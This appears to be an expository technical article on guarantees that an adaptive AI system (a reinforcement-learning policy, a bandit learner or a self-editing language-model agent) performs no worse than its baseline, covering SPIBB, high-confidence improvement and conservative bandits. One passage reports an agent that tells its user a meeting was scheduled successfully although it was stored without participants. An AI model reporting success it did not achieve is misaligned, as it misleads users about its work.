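# Guaranteeing that an adaptive AI system does no worse than its unchanged baseline

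## What the guarantee says and what counts as doing nothing

An adaptive AI system keeps changing its behaviour after people have begun to rely on it. For example, a website may learn which page layout earns the most clicks, or a language-model agent may rewrite its own instructions after a failed task. Such changes often help, but they can also leave the system worse than if it had been left alone. Researchers in several fields have looked for methods that prevent this or make it unlikely. These methods guarantee that the system will do no worse, or only slightly worse, than its *baseline*, the version that would have kept running if nothing had changed.

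The guarantee matters most where a bad update can stay in force for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of learning systems that run on many separate devices, which nobody can patch quickly, and of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may show only after several years.

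### Policies, rewards and the parts of an agent

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation $x$, possibly at random. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, measure a policy by its expected return,

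$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value $V^{\pi}(x)$ is the same sum for a run that starts in situation $x$. If a system handles separate tasks and earns 1 for each task it solves and 0 for each it fails, its expected reward per task is simply its success rate.

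*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a *harness*, the code that wraps around the model and controls how it runs. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, memory, validators, permission limits and execution loops as parts of the harness. The model by itself is stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the harness keeps any information that later calls need. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop has a prompt containing the shop's rules, a memory holding notes on past cases, tools for looking up orders and sending money, and control code that sets how often it retries before a person takes over.

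Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write version $k$ of an agent as

$$A^{(k)} = (M^{(k)}, H^{(k)}; E^{(k)}),$$

with $M$ for the model, $H$ for the harness and $E$ for the environment in which the agent works. They add an *improver*, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes on the strength of feedback. In many self-modifying agents $M$ never changes. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) retrieves a stored skill, carries it out through a frozen model, and then uses the feedback to rewrite its skill library. Its behaviour shifts all the same, because the model reads a different memory the next time. An edit to the harness can therefore change the policy, and the guarantees of reinforcement learning at least make sense for such an agent. Whether anyone can establish them for it is a harder matter.

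### Three meanings of doing nothing

The phrase "no worse than doing nothing" is ambiguous, and the literature uses it in three ways.

Doing nothing can mean leaving the starting version running. Laroche and colleagues use the term "baseline" in this sense, for the policy that was already running and that produced the data the new policy learns from. For the refund agent, we also have to specify which parts stay fixed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) documents agents that degrade after deployment, even though their model weights are frozen, because the contents of their memory drift from session to session. An agent whose memory keeps filling is therefore still changing, even if nobody edits its prompt. Here, "baseline" means a complete, fixed snapshot of the agent's model, prompt, memory, tools and control code.

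Doing nothing can also mean choosing a known default action. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that has a well-tried landing page and wants to experiment with others. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one option in each round and sees only that option's reward. Each visitor is a round, and the well-tried page is the default, which the learner can go back to in any round.

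Work on side effects uses a third meaning, taking no action at all. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare the state of the world with the state that would have followed if the agent had been inactive, either from the start or only for its last step, and penalise the difference. Inaction is a poor standard for performance, since a blank landing page, for example, earns nothing. It can also be unsafe. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that the stepwise comparison may make agents inclined not to act when safety requires them to. The guarantees below all compare a system with its earlier behaviour or with a default that works.

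### Four forms of the guarantee

The *average guarantee* concerns one new policy that replaces the baseline once. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) has it in a single line:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline, $\zeta$ is the tolerated loss in expected return, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If return is measured as success rate, $\zeta = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$ mean that, with 95% probability, the new policy solves at most two fewer tasks per hundred than the baseline. The guarantee can fail because the learner has only limited data, which may be unrepresentative. Laroche and colleagues handle this by copying the baseline wherever data are scarce. The formula covers the policy that results from learning and does not limit losses during learning.

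For a system that experiments while it serves people, that cost is the main worry. The manager in Wu and colleagues' story cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point in time. The *running-total guarantee* expresses this as

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s^{0} \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $r_s$ is the reward in round $s$, $r_s^0$ is what the default would have earned in that round, and $\alpha$ is the permitted shortfall, 0.1 in the story. The words "for every $t$" do most of the work. Suppose the default earns 100 a day, and a trial of some new page would earn 20. On the first day the trial breaks the guarantee, since the required minimum is 90. After seven days on the default the same trial is just permissible: the total comes to 720, and the minimum for eight days is 720. The surplus that builds up in the meantime is the exploration budget.

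Researchers measure the running total differently. When rewards are noisy, Wu and colleagues apply the constraint to expected rewards and require it to hold with high probability, whereas *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the learner actually receives. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets a stricter constraint still, requiring every round to earn at least $(1-\alpha)$ of the baseline's reward. This rules out the 20-a-day trial, however large the surplus.

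An agent that edits itself over and over faces a string of separate decisions. At each one an acceptance test compares the *incumbent* $p$, the version now in use, with a *candidate* $q$, a proposed replacement. The *true-improvement guarantee* is what Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call soundness:

$$\text{the test accepts } q \text{ in place of } p \;\Rightarrow\; J(q) > J(p).$$

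$J$ stands for true quality, which may depend on everything the system will ever do and which perhaps no procedure can compute. A grader, such as a test suite, a person or another model, gives only partial evidence of it. The practical guarantee therefore limits the chance of a false acceptance. If $q$ is not truly better than $p$, the test accepts it with probability at most $\delta$. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for each candidate separately. If every accepted change were a true improvement, $J$ would rise at every step and the latest version would have to beat the baseline. But each step carries a small chance of error, so that conclusion becomes less certain as the steps accumulate.

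Finally, the *case-by-case guarantee* rules out a loss anywhere. Nadjahi and colleagues define a policy improvement by the condition

$$V^{\pi}(x) \ge V^{\pi_b}(x) \quad \text{for every situation } x.$$

For tasks that a system either always solves or always fails, the case-by-case condition means that the new version fails no task that the old one solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the term *negative flip* for a task that goes from right to wrong. A policy that satisfies the case-by-case condition also satisfies the average one, with $\zeta = 0$. The converse is false, as a small example shows.

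### Seventy tasks against seventy-four

Suppose the baseline solves 70 of 100 tasks. A new version solves 10 of the 30 tasks that the baseline failed but fails 6 of the 70 that the baseline solved, for a net gain of four and a total of 74. Both versions solve 64 tasks, and neither solves the remaining 20.

We first assume that these 100 tasks are all the work there is and that each version always gives the same answer to a given task. The average guarantee then holds even with $\zeta = 0$, and so does the true-improvement guarantee, because 74 is more than 70. The case-by-case guarantee fails on six tasks.

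The running total depends on the order in which tasks arrive. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and one point per solved task, the new version falls short if the six broken tasks come first, because the baseline would have earned 6 points, the required minimum is 5.4, and the new version has none. If the ten repaired tasks come first, the new version builds a lead that it never loses. The order doesn't affect expected rewards. When tasks arrive at random, the new version earns an expected 0.74 points a round, above the required 0.63. The same version can therefore meet the requirement in expectation but fail it on the actual rewards.

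Now suppose the 100 tasks are only a sample of the work. The two versions differ on 16 tasks, and the new one wins 10 of them. If it were really no better, so that each of the 16 was a coin flip, it would still win 10 or more about 23% of the time. A score of 74 against 70 is therefore weak evidence for any of the guarantees. When an agent's answers vary from run to run, some of the six failures may also be bad luck, and it takes repeated runs to show that the value in those situations really fell.

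Such trades are common. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit a *skill document*, a text file with their workflow and rules for using tools. An edit was kept if it raised the average score on a validation set, which is the usual practice. The accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks already solved, depending on the benchmark. In the example above, the share is 6 out of 70, or 8.6%. Replacing the whole model has the same effect. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open-weight models in which the newer model's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher. On a set of short programming problems, the older models had solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the pair, and the newer models failed 17 to 40 of those. Asked about the loudest animal on Earth, one older model correctly answered "blue whale", while its successor answered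 "howler monkey".

Whether ten gains justify six losses depends on the tasks. They do if the tasks are interchangeable, but probably not if one of the six is the monthly payroll. Fu and colleagues list regressions on "rare but important tasks" among the hard unsolved problems of self-changing harnesses. Judging by these figures, most edits seem unable to meet a guarantee that literally covers "every situation". A list of tasks that must never break is a more realistic target, though it protects only the tasks somebody thought to include.

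### Why never changing is not enough

Never changing anything satisfies all four guarantees with certainty and needs no data. The expected return equals the baseline's. The running total equals the default's, so it is above $(1-\alpha)$ times the default's. There are no acceptances, so none are false, and no situation gets worse. A proof that a method does no worse than its baseline therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the method is useful.

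Each field has its own way of excluding the empty solution of leaving the baseline unchanged. Laroche and colleagues maximise estimated return subject to the constraint. Their algorithm departs from the baseline only for actions that appear in the data at least a set number of times. They note that this threshold must be high enough for safety but low enough for improvement. If it is raised without limit, the new policy is the same as the old one. In bandit problems, the agent must also have low *regret*, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. An agent that stays with a default worth 100 a day when another option would bring 110 adds 10 to its regret every day. Wu and colleagues count an agent as failing to learn unless its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

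For acceptance tests, Moser and colleagues pair soundness with completeness, meaning that the test should accept every candidate that is truly better. The statistical counterpart is *power*, the chance that a test accepts such a candidate. ZayxShawn states that the error bound in *PACE* does not control power, and one of the experiments shows how much improvement a cautious test can miss. A small language model solved school mathematics problems under a prompt that mildly discouraged it from reasoning, and removing that discouragement raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The rule "keep whatever scores higher" gained 18 points, but 17% of the changes it accepted brought no real improvement. The *PACE* test accepted no such change and gained 14 points. Giving up four points to avoid false acceptances seems reasonable, but the size of the gap is specific to that set-up. With a smaller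 true gain or fewer tasks to test on, a cautious test could accept nothing.

### When the baseline itself declines

All four guarantees compare the new version with the baseline, so none of them sets a minimum level of performance. Suppose an outside service changes and the unchanged baseline drops from 70 solved tasks to 40. A new version that solves the same 40 and one more meets the average, true-improvement and case-by-case guarantees, even though it solves only 41 tasks in total.

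Performance can decline in this way without any fault in the system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' reusable skills, describes how a skill can stop working when interfaces, tools or data formats change, even if nobody has modified the skill. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes that organisational rules and users' own tasks also change. Memory can make these declines worse. In *Experience Rot* (2026), an agent schedules a meeting and correctly enters the participants in a field named "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". The agent repeats what worked before, the service accepts the call and stores a meeting without participants, and the agent reports success to the user. An agent with no memory of the first meeting reads the new definition and succeeds. Across models, agents with earlier experience failed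 on most tasks after a silent change, while agents without it mostly succeeded. In such a case, a snapshot that includes the old memory is a weaker baseline than one with empty memory, so matching it does not show that an adaptive system performs well.

If the baseline declines, the guarantee depends on whether it is measured against the baseline's old reward or its current one. Wu and colleagues first treat the baseline's average reward as known and constant. Under that assumption, the baseline is always safe, because each round of it adds a fraction $\alpha$ of its reward to the surplus. Suppose its reward falls from 100 a day to 80, with $\alpha$ still at 0.1. Measured against the old figure, the minimum is still 90, so every day on the baseline reduces the surplus by 10, and falling back on it is no longer safe. Measured against the current figure, the minimum drops to 72 and the guarantee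 is easy to keep, but it is a weaker guarantee, and someone must keep running the baseline on part of the work to know the current figure. Anyone who needs a floor has to state it separately as a fixed number (60 tasks in 100, say), and accept that after a bad enough change in the world, no available version may reach it.

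## Learning from past records with the baseline as fallback

A system that has run for some time usually has records of the situations it met, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. *Safe policy improvement* means computing, from these records alone, a new policy that is probably no worse than the baseline that produced them. The goal is the average guarantee, with a tolerated loss $\zeta$ and an error probability $\delta$. The new policy runs only after the computation is finished, so learning it doesn't reduce the reward. This is difficult because the new policy will favour some actions that the baseline rarely took, and the records contain little about those.

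### Reweighting old runs

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, estimate how well a candidate would have done by giving more weight to past runs that the candidate would have been likely to produce. This is *importance weighting*. The weight of a run with $T$ steps is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid x_t)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the candidate takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi_b(a \mid x)$ is the same probability for the baseline. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take the recorded action at one step, and equally likely at all the others, the run counts double. Multiplying each run's return by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return. This requires no model of the environment, though it does assume that the environment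 stays the same.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. Thomas and colleagues therefore compute a lower confidence bound, a number that the candidate's true expected return exceeds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their most cautious version scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and caps each weighted return at a constant $c$. If the $n$ capped values have mean $\bar{Y}$ and variance $s^2$, the bound is

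$$\bar{Y} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Both deductions shrink as the number of runs grows. The cap can only lower the average, so the guarantee still holds, but a low cap may hide much of what makes the candidate good.

The user chooses $\delta$ and a required return, for example the baseline's. The algorithm searches one fifth of the runs for a promising candidate and computes the bound for it on the other four fifths. If the bound reaches the required return, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in place. Some methods with hard constraints on behaviour use the same fallback. The algorithm splits the runs because a search through many policies will find some that look good on those particular runs by luck. Even testing just two policies on the same data and keeping one that passes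 can double the error probability.

The cautious bound makes no assumption about how the weighted returns are distributed, and as a result it can be lower than necessary. In a simulation with a distribution of roughly the right shape, its 95% bounds were never wrong in 100,000 trials. Thomas and colleagues offer two less strict versions. One treats the average as normally distributed. The other, the *bootstrap*, resamples the runs 2,000 times to see how much the average varies, and its error rate in the simulation was close to the permitted 5%. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, the cautious bound produced a better policy from 900 runs. When the procedure ran repeatedly and collected new data with each improved policy, the bootstrap version needed as few as 50. Under any of the three bounds, the procedure wrongly accepted fewer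 than 0.6% of policies on Mountain Car, and none on a small grid or on an advertising problem built from a large company's data. One weakness is that the required return in these tests was itself an estimate of the initial policy's return, and $\delta$ does not cover an error in that estimate.

The risk of accepting a bad policy also grows with repeated use. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds at $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so no longer provides any guarantee. The method is still in use. For example, *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) combines importance weights with a bootstrap bound to assess new driving policies on data from the current one.

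### Why long tasks defeat the weights

Suppose that at every step the baseline takes the usual action with probability 0.8 and the candidate takes it with probability 0.96. Each usual action multiplies the weight by 1.2, and each unusual one multiplies it by 0.2. After 20 steps, a run of only usual actions has a weight of $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. Only about 1.2% of the baseline's runs look like this, but 44% of the candidate's would. In 1,000 recorded runs, about a dozen therefore represent nearly half of what the candidate would do. If the task has 50 steps, a run of only usual actions has a weight of about 9,100 and occurs only once in about 70,000 recorded runs. Most sets of records would contain no such run, so the estimate would usually be too low.

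The cap doesn't solve this. With $c = 38$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 runs, the first deduction in the bound is 0.33, on a scale where a perfect return is 1. A lower cap reduces the deduction but throws away the runs that matter most. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data such methods need grow exponentially with the length of the task. This is no obstacle for a system that makes one decision per customer, but for an agent that takes fifty steps to finish a job, the likely output is "No Solution Found", however good the candidate is.

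### Comparing both policies in the same possible world

Another approach is to build a model of the environment from the records, and to ask how wrong that model could be. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider the set $\Xi$ of all environments that are close enough to the estimated one to be plausible. The more often the records contain an action in a given situation, the less its consequences can vary within $\Xi$. They then look for the policy that solves

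$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\ \big[\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big],$$

where $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in environment $\xi$. The baseline scores exactly 0 here, so the best policy cannot score less, and as long as the true environment is in $\Xi$ it is no worse than the baseline.

It matters that the same $\xi$ appears twice. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline returns either −10 or 10, depending on an unknown fact about the environment, and another policy returns −9 or 11. The other policy is better by 1 in both cases, but a test that compares its worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (10) would still reject it. Paired evaluation uses the same idea. It runs two versions on the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores.

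The exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known and probably none exists. Petrik and colleagues instead use an approximation that assumes the consequences of the baseline's own actions are known perfectly. In a simulation of trading energy with a battery, this approximation gave the best results in most cases. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline sometimes tries every action, the assumption amounts to trusting the whole model and so removes the protection.

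### Copying the baseline where the records are thin

Laroche and colleagues' own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), is simpler. It works on *pairs* of a situation and an action available in it.

1. Count how often each pair occurs in the records.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than $N$ visits as uncertain.
3. Estimate a model of the environment from the observed frequencies.
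4. Find the policy with the highest return in that model, with one restriction: an uncertain action keeps exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.

To carry out the last step, the algorithm estimates the value of every action under the current policy. In each situation it then moves all the probability it is free to move onto the best of the well-recorded actions. It repeats this until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions:

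| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough visits? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but a few lucky outcomes could explain that, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 1 has the lowest estimate and keeps its probability too. A looser variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it, so it would drop action 1 and give action 3 a probability of 0.8.

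For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy loses no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{X}|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi,\widehat{M}) - \rho(\pi_b,\widehat{M})\big].$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $\widehat{M}$ is the estimated model. The first term is the largest loss that errors in the model could cause. The bracket is the improvement the model predicts, which offsets part of that loss.

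The proof treats the copied choices as part of the environment, so the new policy is left with only the decisions that have at least $N$ visits. The baseline was making the copied choices when it produced the records, so the records also show what tends to happen during a stretch of them. The theorem therefore requires records from the baseline itself, but it does not require them to cover every action well, which would be necessary if the algorithm simply optimised the model.

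### How it performed

The main experiment used a grid of 25 cells in which an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. A move went in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.95. The baseline had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated records of 10 to 10,000 runs, trained a policy with each method, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. They looked at the average result and also at the average over the worst 1% of repetitions, to identify methods that do well on average but sometimes do badly.

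Ordinary learning, which optimises the estimated model without restriction, beat the baseline on average but often produced terrible policies. This happened even with large sets of records, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice, and a single lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. Both versions of SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1%, apart from slight losses by the strict version with a low $N$ and only 10 runs. With $N = 20$, SPIBB was still close to optimal on the larger sets. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, but the best setting Laroche and colleagues found for it was $\delta = 0.9$, which gives little confidence.

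How well copying the baseline works depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated environments with 50 situations, ordinary learning performed better than SPIBB on small sets of records when the baseline was poor, and it was also safer. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB versions were safe in the worst 1% of repetitions, where "safe" allows for the small losses that the theorem tolerates. A deployed system that people already rely on is probably closer to this second case.

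They also trained a neural network to fly a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, so the same situation never comes up twice. They therefore replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which adds up how similar the recorded situations are to the present one. Ordinary training made the policy worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average with $N$ as low as 1, and on the baseline's worst 10% of results once $N$ was at least 8.

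### Eight million visits per pair

None of these thresholds comes from the theory. Laroche and colleagues also give a formula for how many visits would be enough if every pair had to be well recorded:

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{X}|}}{\delta}.$$

The grid has 25 situations, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and a largest return of 1. We tolerate a loss of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05. The fraction in front is $8/(0.01 \times 0.0025) = 320{,}000$ and the logarithm is about 25.6, so $N$ is about 8.2 million visits for each of the 100 situation-action pairs. If the baseline takes some action once in every hundred visits to a cell, it must visit that cell about 820 million times. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) derive a factor of 32 instead of 8 for SPIBB's own theorem, which raises the requirement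 to about 33 million visits for every pair on which the new policy may depart from the baseline.

At the experiment's $N = 20$, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The first term of $\zeta$ is 128, but every return lies between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 1 anyway. Leaving the predicted improvement aside, the bound falls below 1 only when $N$ exceeds roughly 328,000 visits. In practice people tune $N$, so they have good experimental evidence that copying the baseline prevents disasters, but no proven limit on the loss. That evidence is still worth having, but a report that a system "uses a provably safe algorithm" would be misleading if $N$ was 20.

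The term $2^{|\mathcal{X}|}$ allows for any action leading to any situation. Wienhöft and colleagues rewrite the environment so that each step has at most two outcomes, without changing the policies or their returns. The required number of visits then grows with the logarithm of the number of situations instead of in proportion to that number. The saving is large in a big environment but smaller on our grid, where the logarithm containing $2^{|\mathcal{X}|}$ was only 25.6 and most of the eight million required visits come from the discount and the small tolerated loss.

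### Partial changes and unknown baselines

SPIBB either fixes the probability of an action or frees it entirely. Nadjahi and colleagues' soft version allows partial changes. Each situation gets an error budget, and moving probability to or from an action uses up more of it if the action has few visits. The soft version did better than the original in their experiments, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that its safety proof relies on an assumption that can fail, namely that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. If a situation leads to one of $n$ others with equal probability, each of those has on average only $1/n$ of the visits, so the uncertainty about it is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. With a discount of 0.95, $n = 2$ is already enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues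 repaired the algorithm and proved the new version safe, but the variant that performed best in their tests had no such proof. They also found that useful bounds required huge amounts of data.

SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which are missing if, say, the records come from doctors or call-centre staff. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* replaces them with observed frequencies, which adds a term to $\zeta$ that no choice of $N$ can reduce. For the 25-cell grid, with a 0.05 error probability for this step, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs. The practical results are again much better than the theory guarantees. On the helicopter task with 10,000 recorded steps, SPIBB beat the true baseline in 99% of 1,000 trials when given the baseline's probabilities and in 97% when a neural network estimated them. With only 3,000 steps,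 the figures were 93% and 58%.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Little of the mathematics applies to an agent that reads and writes free text. Two customers hardly ever send the same message, so nearly every situation has been seen once or not at all, and SPIBB would copy the baseline everywhere. Pseudo-counts would need a measure of similarity between texts. The helicopter's next position depends smoothly on its current one, whereas "I have received the parcel" and "I have not received the parcel" differ by one word and call for opposite actions. According to the work on estimated baselines, the main limitation of SPIBB methods, even outside language, is the lack of a reliable measure of uncertainty.

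Importance weighting requires the probability of each recorded action under both versions, which many providers of language models do not supply for complete replies. Even when these probabilities are available, the weights can become very large. A model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If a new prompt makes each token of a 200-token reply just 2% more likely, the weight of that reply is about 52.

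A deterministic baseline is worse still. Suppose the refund agent's control code always passes claims above $200 to a person. The records then contain nothing about what happens when the agent settles such a claim itself. SPIBB would keep passing these claims on, and an importance-weighted estimate would leave out whatever the candidate could earn by settling them. Both outcomes are safe, but more logging under this baseline would never lead to an improvement on these claims.

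The fallback rule itself is easier to transfer than the theorems. Instead of counting visits to exact situations, we can sort tasks into a few types, run both versions on a sample of each type, and use the new version only for types where it has proved itself. All other tasks go to the baseline. Since each task now counts as a single decision with a result of 0 or 1, the statistics are much simpler. Let $\hat{d}$ be the new version's measured lead in success rate on $n$ tasks of one type, and let there be $K$ types. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its true value, the true lead in every type is at least

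$$\hat{d} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A type switches to the new version if this number is not negative. With three types, $\delta = 0.05$ and some invented results, the refund agent might look like this:

| Type of task | Tasks tested | Baseline | New version | Lead needed | Version used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel | 1,200 | 70% | 84% | 8.3 points | new |
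| Damaged item | 1,200 | 80% | 83% | 8.3 points | baseline |
| Disputed charge | 40 | 50% | 70% | 45 points | baseline |

A lead of 10 points is enough after about 820 tasks of a type, which a busy shop could reach. The combined system uses the new version only for task types where it is at least as good, so the guarantee also holds if the mix of types changes, such as when lost parcels become more common before Christmas.

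This method leaves some real improvements unused. The 3-point lead on damaged items may well be real, and disputed charges may be too rare ever to be switched from the baseline. Someone also has to maintain the old version for as long as any type depends on it. The guarantee covers only the average within each type, so the new version could still fail on every parcel lost abroad. Whoever defines the types has to do so before seeing the test results, for the same reason that Thomas and colleagues keep their test data separate. The calculation also assumes that tasks don't affect one another, which is doubtful if both versions write to the same memory.

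The rule also loses the main advantage of learning from records, because somebody has to run the new version to measure it. For a programming task with automatic tests, that takes only computing time. A refund conversation is harder to repeat because the recorded customer was answering the old agent, so a realistic trial may have to expose new customers to a version that could be worse.

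## Trying new options within a loss budget

Conservative bandit methods can limit the total loss when a new version has to be tried on real customers. Wu and colleagues designed theirs to keep the running-total guarantee, which means total reward never falls below $1-\alpha$ times what the default would have earned.

### Saving up for a trial

Let $\mu_0$ be the default's average reward, which we treat as known for now. There are $K$ alternatives, and the average reward $\mu_i$ of each is unknown. If the learner plays option $I_s$ in round $s$, the exploration budget after $t$ rounds is

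$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

and the guarantee holds as long as $Z_t$ never falls below zero.

Suppose the refund agent's default version solves 70% of its tasks, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The required minimum is then 0.63 per task. Each task that goes to the default adds 0.07 to the budget, and a trial that is certain to fail uses 0.63, so nine default tasks add enough for one such trial. Most alternatives do better. One that solves half its tasks uses 0.13 per trial, so nine default tasks add enough for almost five trials. An alternative that solves more than 63% adds to the budget.

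Companies often get the same protection more simply, by sending 10% of their traffic to an experiment. Even if the experimental version earns nothing, the other 90% still earns its usual reward. But according to Wu and colleagues, such an experiment may take very long to identify the best option when two are close, and somebody has to decide when to stop. With a loss budget, the share of trials adjusts automatically, because an alternative that does well uses little or none of it.

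### Conservative UCB, step by step

The learner cannot compute $Z_t$, because it doesn't know the alternatives' averages. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, estimates it. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a standard bandit method that keeps a confidence interval around each option's measured average. In every round, the conservative version does the following:

1. It updates the interval for each alternative from the results so far.
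2. It picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end. An option can score high here because it has done well or because it has had few trials.
3. It estimates what the budget would be after playing that option, counting every trial of an alternative, past or present, at the lower end of that alternative's interval.
4. If the estimate is zero or more, it plays the option. Otherwise it plays the default.

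The algorithm thus uses optimistic estimates to choose which option to try and pessimistic estimates to check that trying it stays within the loss budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals contain the true values in every round, so the guarantee also holds in every round.

The pessimism sharply limits trials of even a good alternative. Suppose the refund agent has one alternative, whose true and measured rates of solving tasks are both 80% throughout. We use the simplest interval Wu and colleagues give, scaled to rewards of 0 or 1, with $\delta = 0.05$. After $s$ trials, it extends $\sqrt{\ln(20s^3)/(2s)}$ to each side of the measured rate.

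| Trials so far | Lower end of interval | Estimated shortfall | Default rounds needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 76 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 10.7 | 153 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 12.0 | 171 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 9.5 | 135 |
| 360 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

The agent uses the default for about 170 rounds, and after roughly 100 trials it never needs the default again. The true budget was growing all along, since 0.8 is more than 0.63. The agent used the default only because it didn't know this, and at a loss of 0.1 per round, it solved about 17 fewer tasks as a result.

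Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found the same thing in a simulation. The algorithm's regret was almost as low as that of unconstrained UCB when it checked the constraint against the true averages, but much higher when it used estimated lower bounds. Their improved algorithm instead counts the reward it has actually received from past trials, minus an allowance for luck. If the most promising option is too risky, it plays the most promising one that the loss budget allows before falling back on the default. These changes improved performance in their experiments, although the proven bound is of the same order as before. They also considered checking the constraint only every few days, as a manager might, which leaves time to recover from a bad trial.

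### What the constraint costs

For Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret over $n$ rounds is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

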